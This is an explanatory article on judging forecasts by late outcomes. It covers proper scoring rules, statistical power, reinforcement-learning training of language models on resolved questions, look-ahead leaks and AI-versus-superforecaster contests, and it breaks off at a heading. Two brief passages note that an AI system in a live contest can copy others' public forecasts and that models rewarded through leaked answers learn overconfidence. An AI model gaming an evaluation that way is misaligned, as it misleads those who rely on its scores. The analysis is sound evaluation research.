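# Delayed ground truth: can forecasts, investments and policy advice be checked by how things turn out?

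## What it means to check work, and what a late answer can tell

Ground truth is the correct answer against which statisticians and machine-learning researchers judge a piece of work. For a sum or a crossword, the answer is available as soon as the work is finished. For a weather forecast it arrives the next day, for a share purchase perhaps after ten years, and for a school reform perhaps only once the pupils have grown up and found jobs. Ground truth that arrives this late is called "delayed". The delay has long troubled people who hire forecasters, fund managers and consultants. It now troubles AI developers too, because they train their systems largely by checking the systems' work, and those systems have begun to give forecasts and advice.

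Three examples show how widely jobs vary in how their results can be checked. A mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks line by line that each step follows from the rules. A data analyst puts a probability on an election. On 30 October 2026, for example, Harry Enten of CNN gave the Democrats a 71% chance of winning the US Senate (IBTimes UK, *Analyst Gives Democrats 92% Chance of Winning House, 71% of Taking Senate*, 2026). A consultant tells a manufacturer to enter the Brazilian market.

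The formal proof is a certificate, meaning something delivered with the work that lets a checker confirm at once that the work is correct. Enten had no certificate for his forecast. Readers could inspect his polls and model and find them sensible, but no inspection could settle whether 71% was the right number. He had to wait for the outcome, meaning what happens in the world, which people then use to judge a forecast, a decision or a piece of advice. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the outcome on the night of 3 November. The resolution of a forecasting question is the moment it gets its answer, and also the act of recording that answer. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the outcome, which was four days for Enten. The manufacturer's horizon is years long and has no clear end, since a subsidiary can lose money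 for three years and then do well. Unless the firm wrote down beforehand what would count as success, the question never properly resolves.

### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

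- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- fast: a checker can verify a solution in a few seconds;
- scalable: a checker can verify many solutions at the same time;
- low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Code is tedious to check by reading, but good test cases make checking quick. Wei's example of the opposite is a made-up diet of bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to verify. His "law" is a rule of thumb, and part of his evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He points out that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI systems have so far solved most of them, but adds that a benchmark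 failing those conditions would have struggled to become popular. The reasoning behind the law is still plausible, because a system in training improves by small adjustments and each adjustment needs a signal.

Late outcomes vary in how well they meet the condition of objective truth. Both parties accept who controls the Senate after an election, but a board can argue for a decade about whether entering Brazil was a success. Late outcomes fail on speed by definition. They are only partly scalable, because a computer can score a thousand resolved questions in an instant, but somebody has to wait for the thousand answers, and the manufacturer enters Brazil only once. They fail badly on low noise, because a good forecast can precede a bad result and a bad forecast can precede a good one. The last condition, a graded reward, is easy to meet even though an event either happens or does not.

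### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Write p for the forecast and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happened and x = 0 if it did not. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the two standard rules as losses, so that lower is better:

Brier score: (p − x)²

Log loss: −ln p if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

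A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance has a Brier score of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. The log losses are 0.36 and 1.20. The two rules differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who called an event impossible has an infinite log loss if it happens. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

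Both rules are also proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster cannot expect a better score by stating anything other than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Some rules that look just as reasonable are not proper. Under the absolute loss |p − x|, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better by exaggerating.

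For the Brier score the proof takes one line, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out. Suppose the true chance of the event is q. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p = q. The second term comes from randomness in the outcome, and no forecaster can remove it. When the true probability is 0.7, the second term is 0.21, so even a forecaster who knows that probability has an average Brier score of 0.21 on such questions.

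In practice nobody knows q for a single event, but an observer can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events a forecaster put at 70%, about 70% should happen. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day of the year will be well calibrated but of little help in planning for a particular day. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as calibration allows. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness. If you group many forecasts into bins by stated probability, the average score is the uncertainty of the questions themselves, plus the squared gap between stated and actual frequency in each bin, minus a term for how far the bins' actual frequencies differ from the overall one. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, which is why Gneiting and Raftery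 warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of questions.

The prize can also remove a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the York mathematics department's football prediction tournaments. When the winner takes the whole prize, a player who is behind near the end does best to exaggerate their probabilities and hope. MacKay, leading the 2010 World Cup tournament with a few games left, made his forecasts more cautious to protect his lead.

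### Two forecasters and 320 questions

Now suppose two forecasters answer the same question, whose true chance is 0.7. One says 0.7, which is exactly right. The other says 0.6.

| | Brier score of "0.7" | Brier score of "0.6" | Advantage of "0.7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Expected | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.01 |

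The worse forecaster gets the better score three times in ten. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, but the advantage on any single question is either +0.07 or −0.13. Its variance is 4q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the two forecasts, a formula that MacKay derives, as do Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. Here the variance is 4 × 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0084, so the standard deviation is about 0.092, nine times the expected advantage.

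Averaging over more questions reduces the noise slowly. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.092/√n. Statisticians conventionally look for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which two equally good forecasters would show by luck about one time in twenty. With about 320 questions, an expected gap of 0.01 equals that threshold, so the observed gap would fall short of it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes roughly 660 questions.

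The worse forecaster can also be ahead by chance. Since 0.65 lies halfway between the two forecasts, the forecaster who says 0.6 leads whenever the event happens in fewer than 65% of cases. The probability of that is 35% after ten questions, about 12% after a hundred, and about 2% after 320. Log loss does no better than the Brier score here, and by the same calculation it needs about 340 questions.

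MacKay reaches a similar figure for events at even odds. If a forecaster's probabilities are off by 0.1, it takes 400 questions for a two-standard-deviation gap to separate him from someone who knows the true chances. MacKay himself won the 2010 tournament, over 64 matches, by only 0.002. The runner-up was a head of department who had been copying the bookmakers' odds, and MacKay concluded that he had probably got lucky.

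Tournaments for AI systems have the same limit. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating together, using the 202 questions of a Metaculus AI tournament. With that many questions, the smallest improvement in log loss that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was between 0.023 and 0.061, depending on the set-up. The gap between "0.7" and "0.6" in the example above is 0.022 in log loss, just below the smallest of those figures.

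Large errors show up after far fewer questions, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the error. A forecaster who says 0.3 on questions where the true probability is 0.7 can be detected after about 20. Outcomes can therefore reveal bad forecasters quickly, but ranking decent ones takes much longer. In both cases, the evidence is about the forecaster's record over many questions, and we learn little about any single forecast.

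### What one election can settle

After the 2026 midterms, the pollster and forecaster G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, ranked the final Senate forecasts by Brier score. The forecasts had put the Democrats' chance of winning at anywhere from about 50% (The Economist) to 82% (Silver Bulletin), with his own FiftyPlusOne model second at 79%. Because the Democrats won, he wrote, "the higher number was the better one". The higher number did score better, but the scores don't show which forecast was closest to the real chance. If that chance was 60%, The Economist was much closer to it than Silver Bulletin and still scored far worse.

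Morris also reports that his model beat the prediction market Kalshi on Senate control on all 95 days from August to the election. One election result decided all 95 comparisons, so they are not 95 separate tests. His race-by-race grading rests on many more results and deserves more weight. He also writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, but by the formula above, a forecaster scores 0 only by being certain and right every time.

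Ten years earlier, a similar forecast missed. On the morning of the 2016 presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Clinton lost. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) collects these figures and warns against judging such analyses by their results. FiveThirtyEight's 72% and Enten's 71% are practically the same number, yet one forecast appeared to fail and the other to succeed. If both probabilities were exactly right, the chance of at least one miss was 49%. A single miss at 99% is different because it means either a one-in-a-hundred accident or a bad model, and most people would think a bad model more likely.

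More elections would help, but they come slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that a forecaster who calls three in four presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit tossing a coin. If the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, they found it would take 2,588 years to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster from a rival who always says 85%. Both calculations make generous assumptions, including that elections are independent and that politics does not change in the meantime.

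Each presidential election contains 51 smaller ones, in the states and the District of Columbia, but Grimmer and colleagues show that these provide less evidence than 51 independent elections would if a forecaster's errors in different states are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy has one part that shrinks as states are added and another, proportional to ρ, that shrinks only with more election years. With a correlation of 0.3, the 51 results are worth about three independent ones. The worked example requires 320 questions that are independent in this sense, so 320 races on one November night would not be enough.

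### Five obstacles

Five things can make a late outcome a poor check on the work behind it. First, by the time the outcome is known, the adviser may have given a hundred more pieces of advice of the same quality. Second, chance sometimes gives good work a bad result or bad work a good one. Third, there may be too few cases for luck to average out, as with presidents and entries into Brazil. Fourth, the cause may be unclear, because the manufacturer's profit also depends on the exchange rate, its competitors and dozens of later decisions. Fifth, nobody sees what would have happened had the manufacturer stayed at home, which is why researchers assign decisions at random where they can.

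The fifth obstacle is that the forecast or the advice may change the outcome. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which probabilistic election forecasts made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. A published forecast of a 90% chance of victory could therefore, in principle, help cause the upset that discredits it. Following advice can even remove the evidence needed to check it. If the consultant advises the manufacturer to stay out of Brazil and it does, there will be no Brazilian subsidiary whose accounts anyone could examine.

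## Training language models on questions that have already resolved

Developers who train language models to forecast avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about events that have already happened. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing. If a model's cutoff is June 2024 and the year is now 2026, the developer can look up two years of elections, court rulings and price changes that are missing from that text. She picks one of these events, asks the model about it as though it were still to come, shows the model only news from before a chosen date, and scores the answer immediately, even if the forecast looks six weeks ahead.

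AI developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. This method has worked very well in mathematics and coding. For forecasting, the reward is a proper scoring rule, usually the negative of the Brier score or log loss, so that higher is better.

### One question, step by step

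*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, built at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that makes software for generating forecasting questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same company, follows the same procedure. One example question from that study, with a forecast date of 15 January 2026, was whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026.

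1. The software freezes a collection of news articles at 15 January and, from those articles alone, writes a yes/no question about something that will resolve later.
2. The model in training receives only articles from on or before 15 January. The pipeline goes by the publishers' own time stamps and drops articles with a missing or ambiguous date.
3. A separate language model, the resolver, reads the later news and records whether the event happened. In *Future-as-Label* this was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training never alters the resolver, and the resolver never sees the forecasts. The pipeline discards any question that the resolver can't settle with high confidence.
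4. The model in training writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this four times, and the four answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
5. A program works out the log score of each forecast and subtracts the average of the four. The training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average answers less likely.

The first three steps take place before training starts, so training never has to wait for events to resolve. The reward is based only on the final probability, but the adjustment applies to every word of the reasoning that led to it, and nobody judges whether that reasoning made sense. This is outcome-based supervision, which means rewarding an AI system for how its work turned out, so the reward depends partly on luck.

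### What subtracting the average removes

Suppose a question's true chance of resolving yes is 0.7 and the model's four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The table uses the negative Brier score as the reward because the arithmetic is easier than with the log score.

| Forecast | Reward if yes | Less the average (−0.095) | Reward if no | Less the average (−0.495) | Expected result after subtraction |
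|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.065 | −0.36 | +0.135 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 (twice) | −0.09 | +0.005 | −0.49 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.055 | −0.64 | −0.145 | −0.005 |

Without the subtraction, all four forecasts would score badly whenever the event failed to happen, and the training would push against all of them for no good reason. The subtraction removes this shared luck but not the luck that favours one forecast over another. If the event happens, the training reinforces 0.8 most strongly, and if it doesn't, 0.6. The correct forecast, 0.7, never gets the largest push on a single question and scores best only on average, by 0.01.

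The general formula shows the same thing. Write p for one forecast, m for the mean of the group's forecasts, q for the true chance and x for the outcome. After the subtraction, the random part of a forecast's reward is

2(x − q)(p − m).

This noise is zero for a forecast that agrees with the group and grows as the forecast moves away from it. For the forecast of 0.8, its standard deviation is 0.092 and the expected advantage is 0.01, both the same as in the example of the two forecasters. Asking the model for eight or a hundred forecasts instead of four doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Only more questions can average the noise away, which is why the training sets contain thousands of questions.

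Developers can easily spoil the method by using the usual version of the algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the table, that standard deviation is 0.043 if the event happens and 0.099 if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes both adjustments about equally strong, which weakens the heavier penalty that overconfidence should bring. The same calculation as before then gives an expected result of +0.46 for 0.8 and only +0.10 for 0.7, so the training favours the wrong answer.

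Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove the general result that subtracting the mean leaves the direction of the expected adjustment unchanged, but dividing by the spread changes the probability that the training aims at. With the numbers above, their formula gives a target of about 84% instead of 70%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the two spreads are even more unequal, and the formula gives a target above 90%. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts.

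Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already encountered this problem in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Their model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of exactly 0 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model began mixing Chinese into its English and producing gibberish, so the developers added penalties for both.

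### What the training runs achieved

The 2025 study used 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For each question, Turtel and colleagues picked a random date while the market was open and gave a small model news headlines from before that date. The model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). In a second experiment they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They then tested on 1,265 later questions, where the untrained model had an average Brier score of 0.215 and OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time, had 0.202. The best trained version, which combined seven forecasts per question, reached 0.190. Polymarket's prices at the same moments scored 0.151, so the training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the small model and the traders. Training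 on the 10,000 questions alone, with one forecast each, gave a score of 0.199. It's hard to tell how much the extra 100,000 questions contributed to the further improvement, because the larger run also used more forecasts per question.

*Future-as-Label* used fewer training questions, 5,120, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters. On 293 test questions that people had written for Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family, seven times larger, scored 0.211 without training. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a gap of 0.068 should be detectable with about fifty independent questions, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. On 500 questions from the company's own generator, the improvement was smaller, from 0.243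 to 0.198.

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, started from a stronger model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, describes training the model on about 10,000 questions. Mantic's research software had gathered and stored information on each question beforehand. Training raised the model's Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8. This is a rescaled log score on which answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The typical probability the model gave to what happened rose from about 65% to about 69%. The trained model scored slightly higher than the best general models in the comparison, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never scored as high as the untrained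 model that had them.

Mantic also found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggested this was because the Brier score has a worst possible value and the log score doesn't. In an August 2026 study from Lightning Rod Labs, Turtel and colleagues, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, each time with a different proper scoring rule. On 965 test questions, the untrained model's Brier score was 0.186. Training on the Brier score lowered it to 0.1648 and training on the log score to 0.1653, which is practically a tie. The log version was better calibrated, while the Brier version was slightly better at telling events that happened from events that didn't. Four of the five rules scored between 0.165 and 0.168, and a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% did worst at 0.173.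 The researchers limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which gave the log score a worst possible value too and may explain why it caused less trouble than at Mantic.

Lightning Rod Labs, Mantic and Thinking Machines, whose training service Mantic used, all gain commercially from good results, which makes the work of Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, especially useful. They trained GLM-4.5-Air both to search a dated news archive and to make the final forecast. They asked about each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates, which made 3,965 tasks. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, but it still clearly trailed the Polymarket crowd. These scores aren't comparable with the figures above, because many of the questions have more than two possible answers and the score adds up the errors over all of them.

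Several dates per event do not give several independent outcomes, just as Morris's 95 days of Senate forecasts were not 95 independent tests. The extra dates still helped. A version trained on the same 1,028 events with one date each reached only 0.668, and the difference was greatest for forecasts more than 14 days ahead. A plausible explanation is that the model learned how much to conclude from a little evidence and how much from a lot.

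Ye and colleagues also trained their own model with OpenForecaster, another group's earlier method, which uses news articles selected in advance. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark and worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other, though the margins of error overlap in both cases. The general idea has worked for several groups, but a particular recipe may not work as well with a new model and new questions.

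### Outcomes or market prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford master's thesis, places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability" because the answer comes late but does come. Levy points out that a developer could use either the outcome of an event or its probability as the ground truth. If the question is whether a die will show a six, the outcome is yes or no and the probability is 1/6. The probability would be better for training because it isn't affected by luck, but nobody knows it for real events.

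He measured how this noise affects training by using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. He trained a small model in three ways. The first version was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. The second version's reward depended on a weighted coin toss, so a problem with the answer 60 counted as 100 with 60% probability and as 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first version answered about 75% of the problems correctly, the format-only version about 67.5%, and the coin-toss version about 65%, so at that scale training on noisy outcomes was no better than rewarding format alone.

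Levy therefore trained models on market prices instead of outcomes, using the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. He rewarded a model for a low expected log loss, calculated as if the current market price were the true probability. Training reduced the losses of three small models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from between 1.0 and 1.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4. Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.62 with the same short news summaries. Longer summaries helped Claude much more than they helped the small models.

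Scoring forecasts against market prices removes the wait for outcomes and most of the noise, but it trains a model to agree with traders and never rewards it for being right when they are wrong. This matters little today, because the market beat every model in the 2025 Turtel study, but it would matter a lot for a system meant to outdo the market. Heavily traded prices also exist only for questions that interest many people, and few traders will bet on whether one manufacturer should enter Brazil.

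Levy's own attempt to train on outcomes failed, with the models ending up answering 50% to every question. Later work suggests that the problem was scale and technique. The successful runs used between two and 200 times as many tasks as the 512 examples in his coin-toss experiment. In an October 2026 note, Levy says that he divided by the group's standard deviation throughout and regrets it because it weakens his results on outcomes. The main argument for using prices is therefore speed. He estimates that known probabilities would make training orders of magnitude faster.

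### What the models learn

A Brier score can improve because the forecasts draw on more knowledge of the world or because they express the same knowledge in better-calibrated probabilities. Much of the gain in these studies seems to come from better calibration. In the comparison of five scoring rules, training on the Brier score cut the average calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. The model's ability to rank events improved much less. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the model gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72% of the time before training and 75% after.

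Ye and colleagues separated skill at finding articles from skill at stating probabilities by having different models forecast from the same sets of articles. Given identical articles, their trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 in Brier score. When the same model made the forecasts, using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model was also 0.035 better when neither had any articles, so more than half of its advantage in stating probabilities didn't depend on reading the news.

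A developer might therefore do nearly as well with much less computing by leaving the model unchanged and correcting its probabilities afterwards with a simple formula fitted to past questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for a comparison of this method with training, using the same data, model and computing budget for both. Until someone runs that comparison, the figures are better evidence that resolved questions teach a model to be less overconfident than that they teach it to foresee events.

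Reinforcement learning may not be essential for training on resolved questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, using 11,488 pairs from published results. Training directly on the known winners gave 77.1% accuracy. Reinforcement learning, which also made the model explain its choice, gave 71.35%. Both methods learned from the recorded results, though the explanations may justify the lower accuracy for a person who has to decide whether to trust the prediction.

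### How the answers leak

All of this depends on the model not having seen the outcome. A backtest is a test on past events in which the system is supposed to see only what people knew at the time. If information from after the forecast date reaches the system, that is a look-ahead leak. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found several ways these leaks happen.

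Search engines are the most obvious source of leaked information. Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict results to pages from before a given date, but publishers update old pages and surround them with links to newer stories. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of these filters on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A model had a Brier score of 0.24 when it forecast from clean pages and 0.10 when it used the leakiest ones. That difference is larger than any gain from training in the yes/no studies above. Removing pages with the wrong date isn't always enough, because search engines rank old pages by what matters today. When Paleka and colleagues searched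 Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently.

The choice of questions can give answers away too. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and that in 2025 a researcher collects questions that have resolved. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can be in the collection only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one earlier set of forecasting questions, and at least 10% of another, had this flaw. When software writes questions from later news, the details in a question can also reveal its answer. One such set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Simple classifiers could answer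 over 80% of that set's questions correctly. *Future-as-Label* reduces this risk by writing questions only from earlier news. The safest rule is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have become known by now.

Leaks can also pass from one training question to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to forecast the primaries. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by going through the questions once, in chronological order, and starting their test only after the last training question had resolved. The later studies were less strict. In *Future-as-Label* the training forecasts end on 30 January 2025 and the test forecasts begin on 1 February, but the horizons run to several weeks, so some training outcomes must fall inside the test period. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December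 2025, while its test comes from the second quarter of 2025. Its model had therefore received rewards for events later than those in the test, unlike the general models it narrowly beat. The model may not have benefited from this, but it's a good reason not to put much weight on the narrow win.

Small leaks can improve a forecast's score disproportionately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². If the forecast without the leak was 0.4 and the event happened, the Brier score is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves to 0.7 and the score falls to 0.09, so the leak gives three-quarters of the improvement that would come from knowing the answer.

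The standard test for such leaks compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The test still indicated a leak in four of them. A model knows most about the months just before its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse the further events are from that date, which looks just like a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects, however many questions there are. They recommend either looking for a sudden jump in scores exactly at the cutoff, since memorised answers stop abruptly while legitimate knowledge fades gradually, or comparing the model with one that has an earlier cutoff.

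If some articles in the training data leak the answer, the model earns the highest rewards by following the articles closely and forecasting near 0% or 100%. It should then learn to trust its sources too much, and would be overconfident when forecasting events whose outcomes are not yet known.

### When the resolver is wrong

The resolver also makes mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% in earlier work that resolved questions automatically. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues argue that such errors add noise that the model can't exploit, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. They are right about that, but the noise can still bias the forecasts. Suppose the resolver gets 3% of answers wrong at random. It will record about 4% of events with a true chance of 1% as having happened, and a model that follows its rewards will learn to forecast 4%. For events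 with a 50% chance, the errors cancel out. The damage is therefore greatest for rare events, where a forecast of 4% instead of 1% could matter a great deal to an insurer or a public health agency.

### A short past that keeps moving

Training can use only the period between the model's cutoff and today, which limits how far ahead the forecasts can look. In *Future-as-Label* the horizons ranged from days to several weeks, and in the comparison of scoring rules from 7 to 90 days. Ye and colleagues' training forecasts covered seven months. To train on five-year forecasts, a developer in 2026 would need a model trained on nothing written after 2021. Such a model would be far weaker than current ones and would lack the recent information that current forecasts need. Questions from a short window are also less independent than their number suggests. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* run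 from July 2024 to January 2025, and many of the political and economic questions from those months must have depended on the US presidential election in November.

Each new model has a later cutoff, which removes questions from the start of the window. If Mantic started again with a model whose cutoff was January 2026, all 10,000 of its questions would fall in the period covered by the model's training data. Telling the model to disregard what it knows doesn't solve this, because language models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after a given day (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). Stated cutoffs are also approximate. When Paleka and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official one, it gave the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi from that month, though it may have guessed. They recommend counting from the day the model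 was released, as Ye and colleagues did, which is safer but shortens the window further.

Each day adds only one day of new events to draw on. Software can write more questions about each day, but those questions share the same news and often the same outcomes. Paleka and colleagues think the best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows and then wait. Using resolved questions avoids that wait.

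## AI systems against expert forecasters in live contests

In a live contest, forecasters answer questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the leaks that spoil backtests, through news articles, search results or training text, can't occur. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this point about ForecastBench, one of the two main contests that compare AI systems with expert forecasters.

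Waiting for outcomes delays the results of these contests. Metaculus, which runs the other main contest, opened the first question of its spring 2026 season on 7 January, and the last outcomes arrived in May. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results on 2 September, nearly eight months after the season began. By then, many developers had probably replaced the systems they had entered.

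Live contests also have a weakness, because an AI system can copy the forecasts that other people make public while a question is open.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute published ForecastBench's best-known result in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

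The Institute issues yes/no questions in rounds of 500. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using public data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which the Institute takes from the forecasting sites and prediction markets Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A new AI system first appears on a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. It joins the main ranking, which includes market questions, after 50 days.

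AI systems and superforecasters have answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026) uses the benchmark's public code to explain the adjustment in *The Copier Line*. (Dominus is a pseudonym, but the analysis comes with code that anyone can rerun.) On a market question, the Institute takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price implied 60%, the forecaster gave 70% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market, and submitting that day's price always gives a score of zero.

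The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round, which 39 superforecasters submitted on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on those questions was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. The overall ranking weights market and dataset questions equally, so half of the superforecasters' standing depends on those 57 questions.

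### The parity claim of July 2026

The best AI entry, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. The Institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. All four are above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the Institute could not reject equal accuracy for any of them. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, which the Institute described as a first for any AI system.

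The Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation from that round becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the results could shift depending on which questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the evidence fits parity better than it fits an AI lead.

Cassi's lead on market questions is especially small. By Dominus's figures, its adjusted score was −0.022 against the superforecasters' −0.017, a gap of 0.005. In the earlier example, it took about 320 questions to separate two forecasters with an expected gap of 0.01, and those two answered the same questions. Here the gap is half the size, Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, and the superforecasters answered only 57.

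The preliminary ranking is even weaker evidence. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on it in July, and the Institute said its checks suggested such early results were robust. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking in March 2026, and that only one was by mid-April, after more questions had resolved.

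### Metaculus's professionals and the ten best bots

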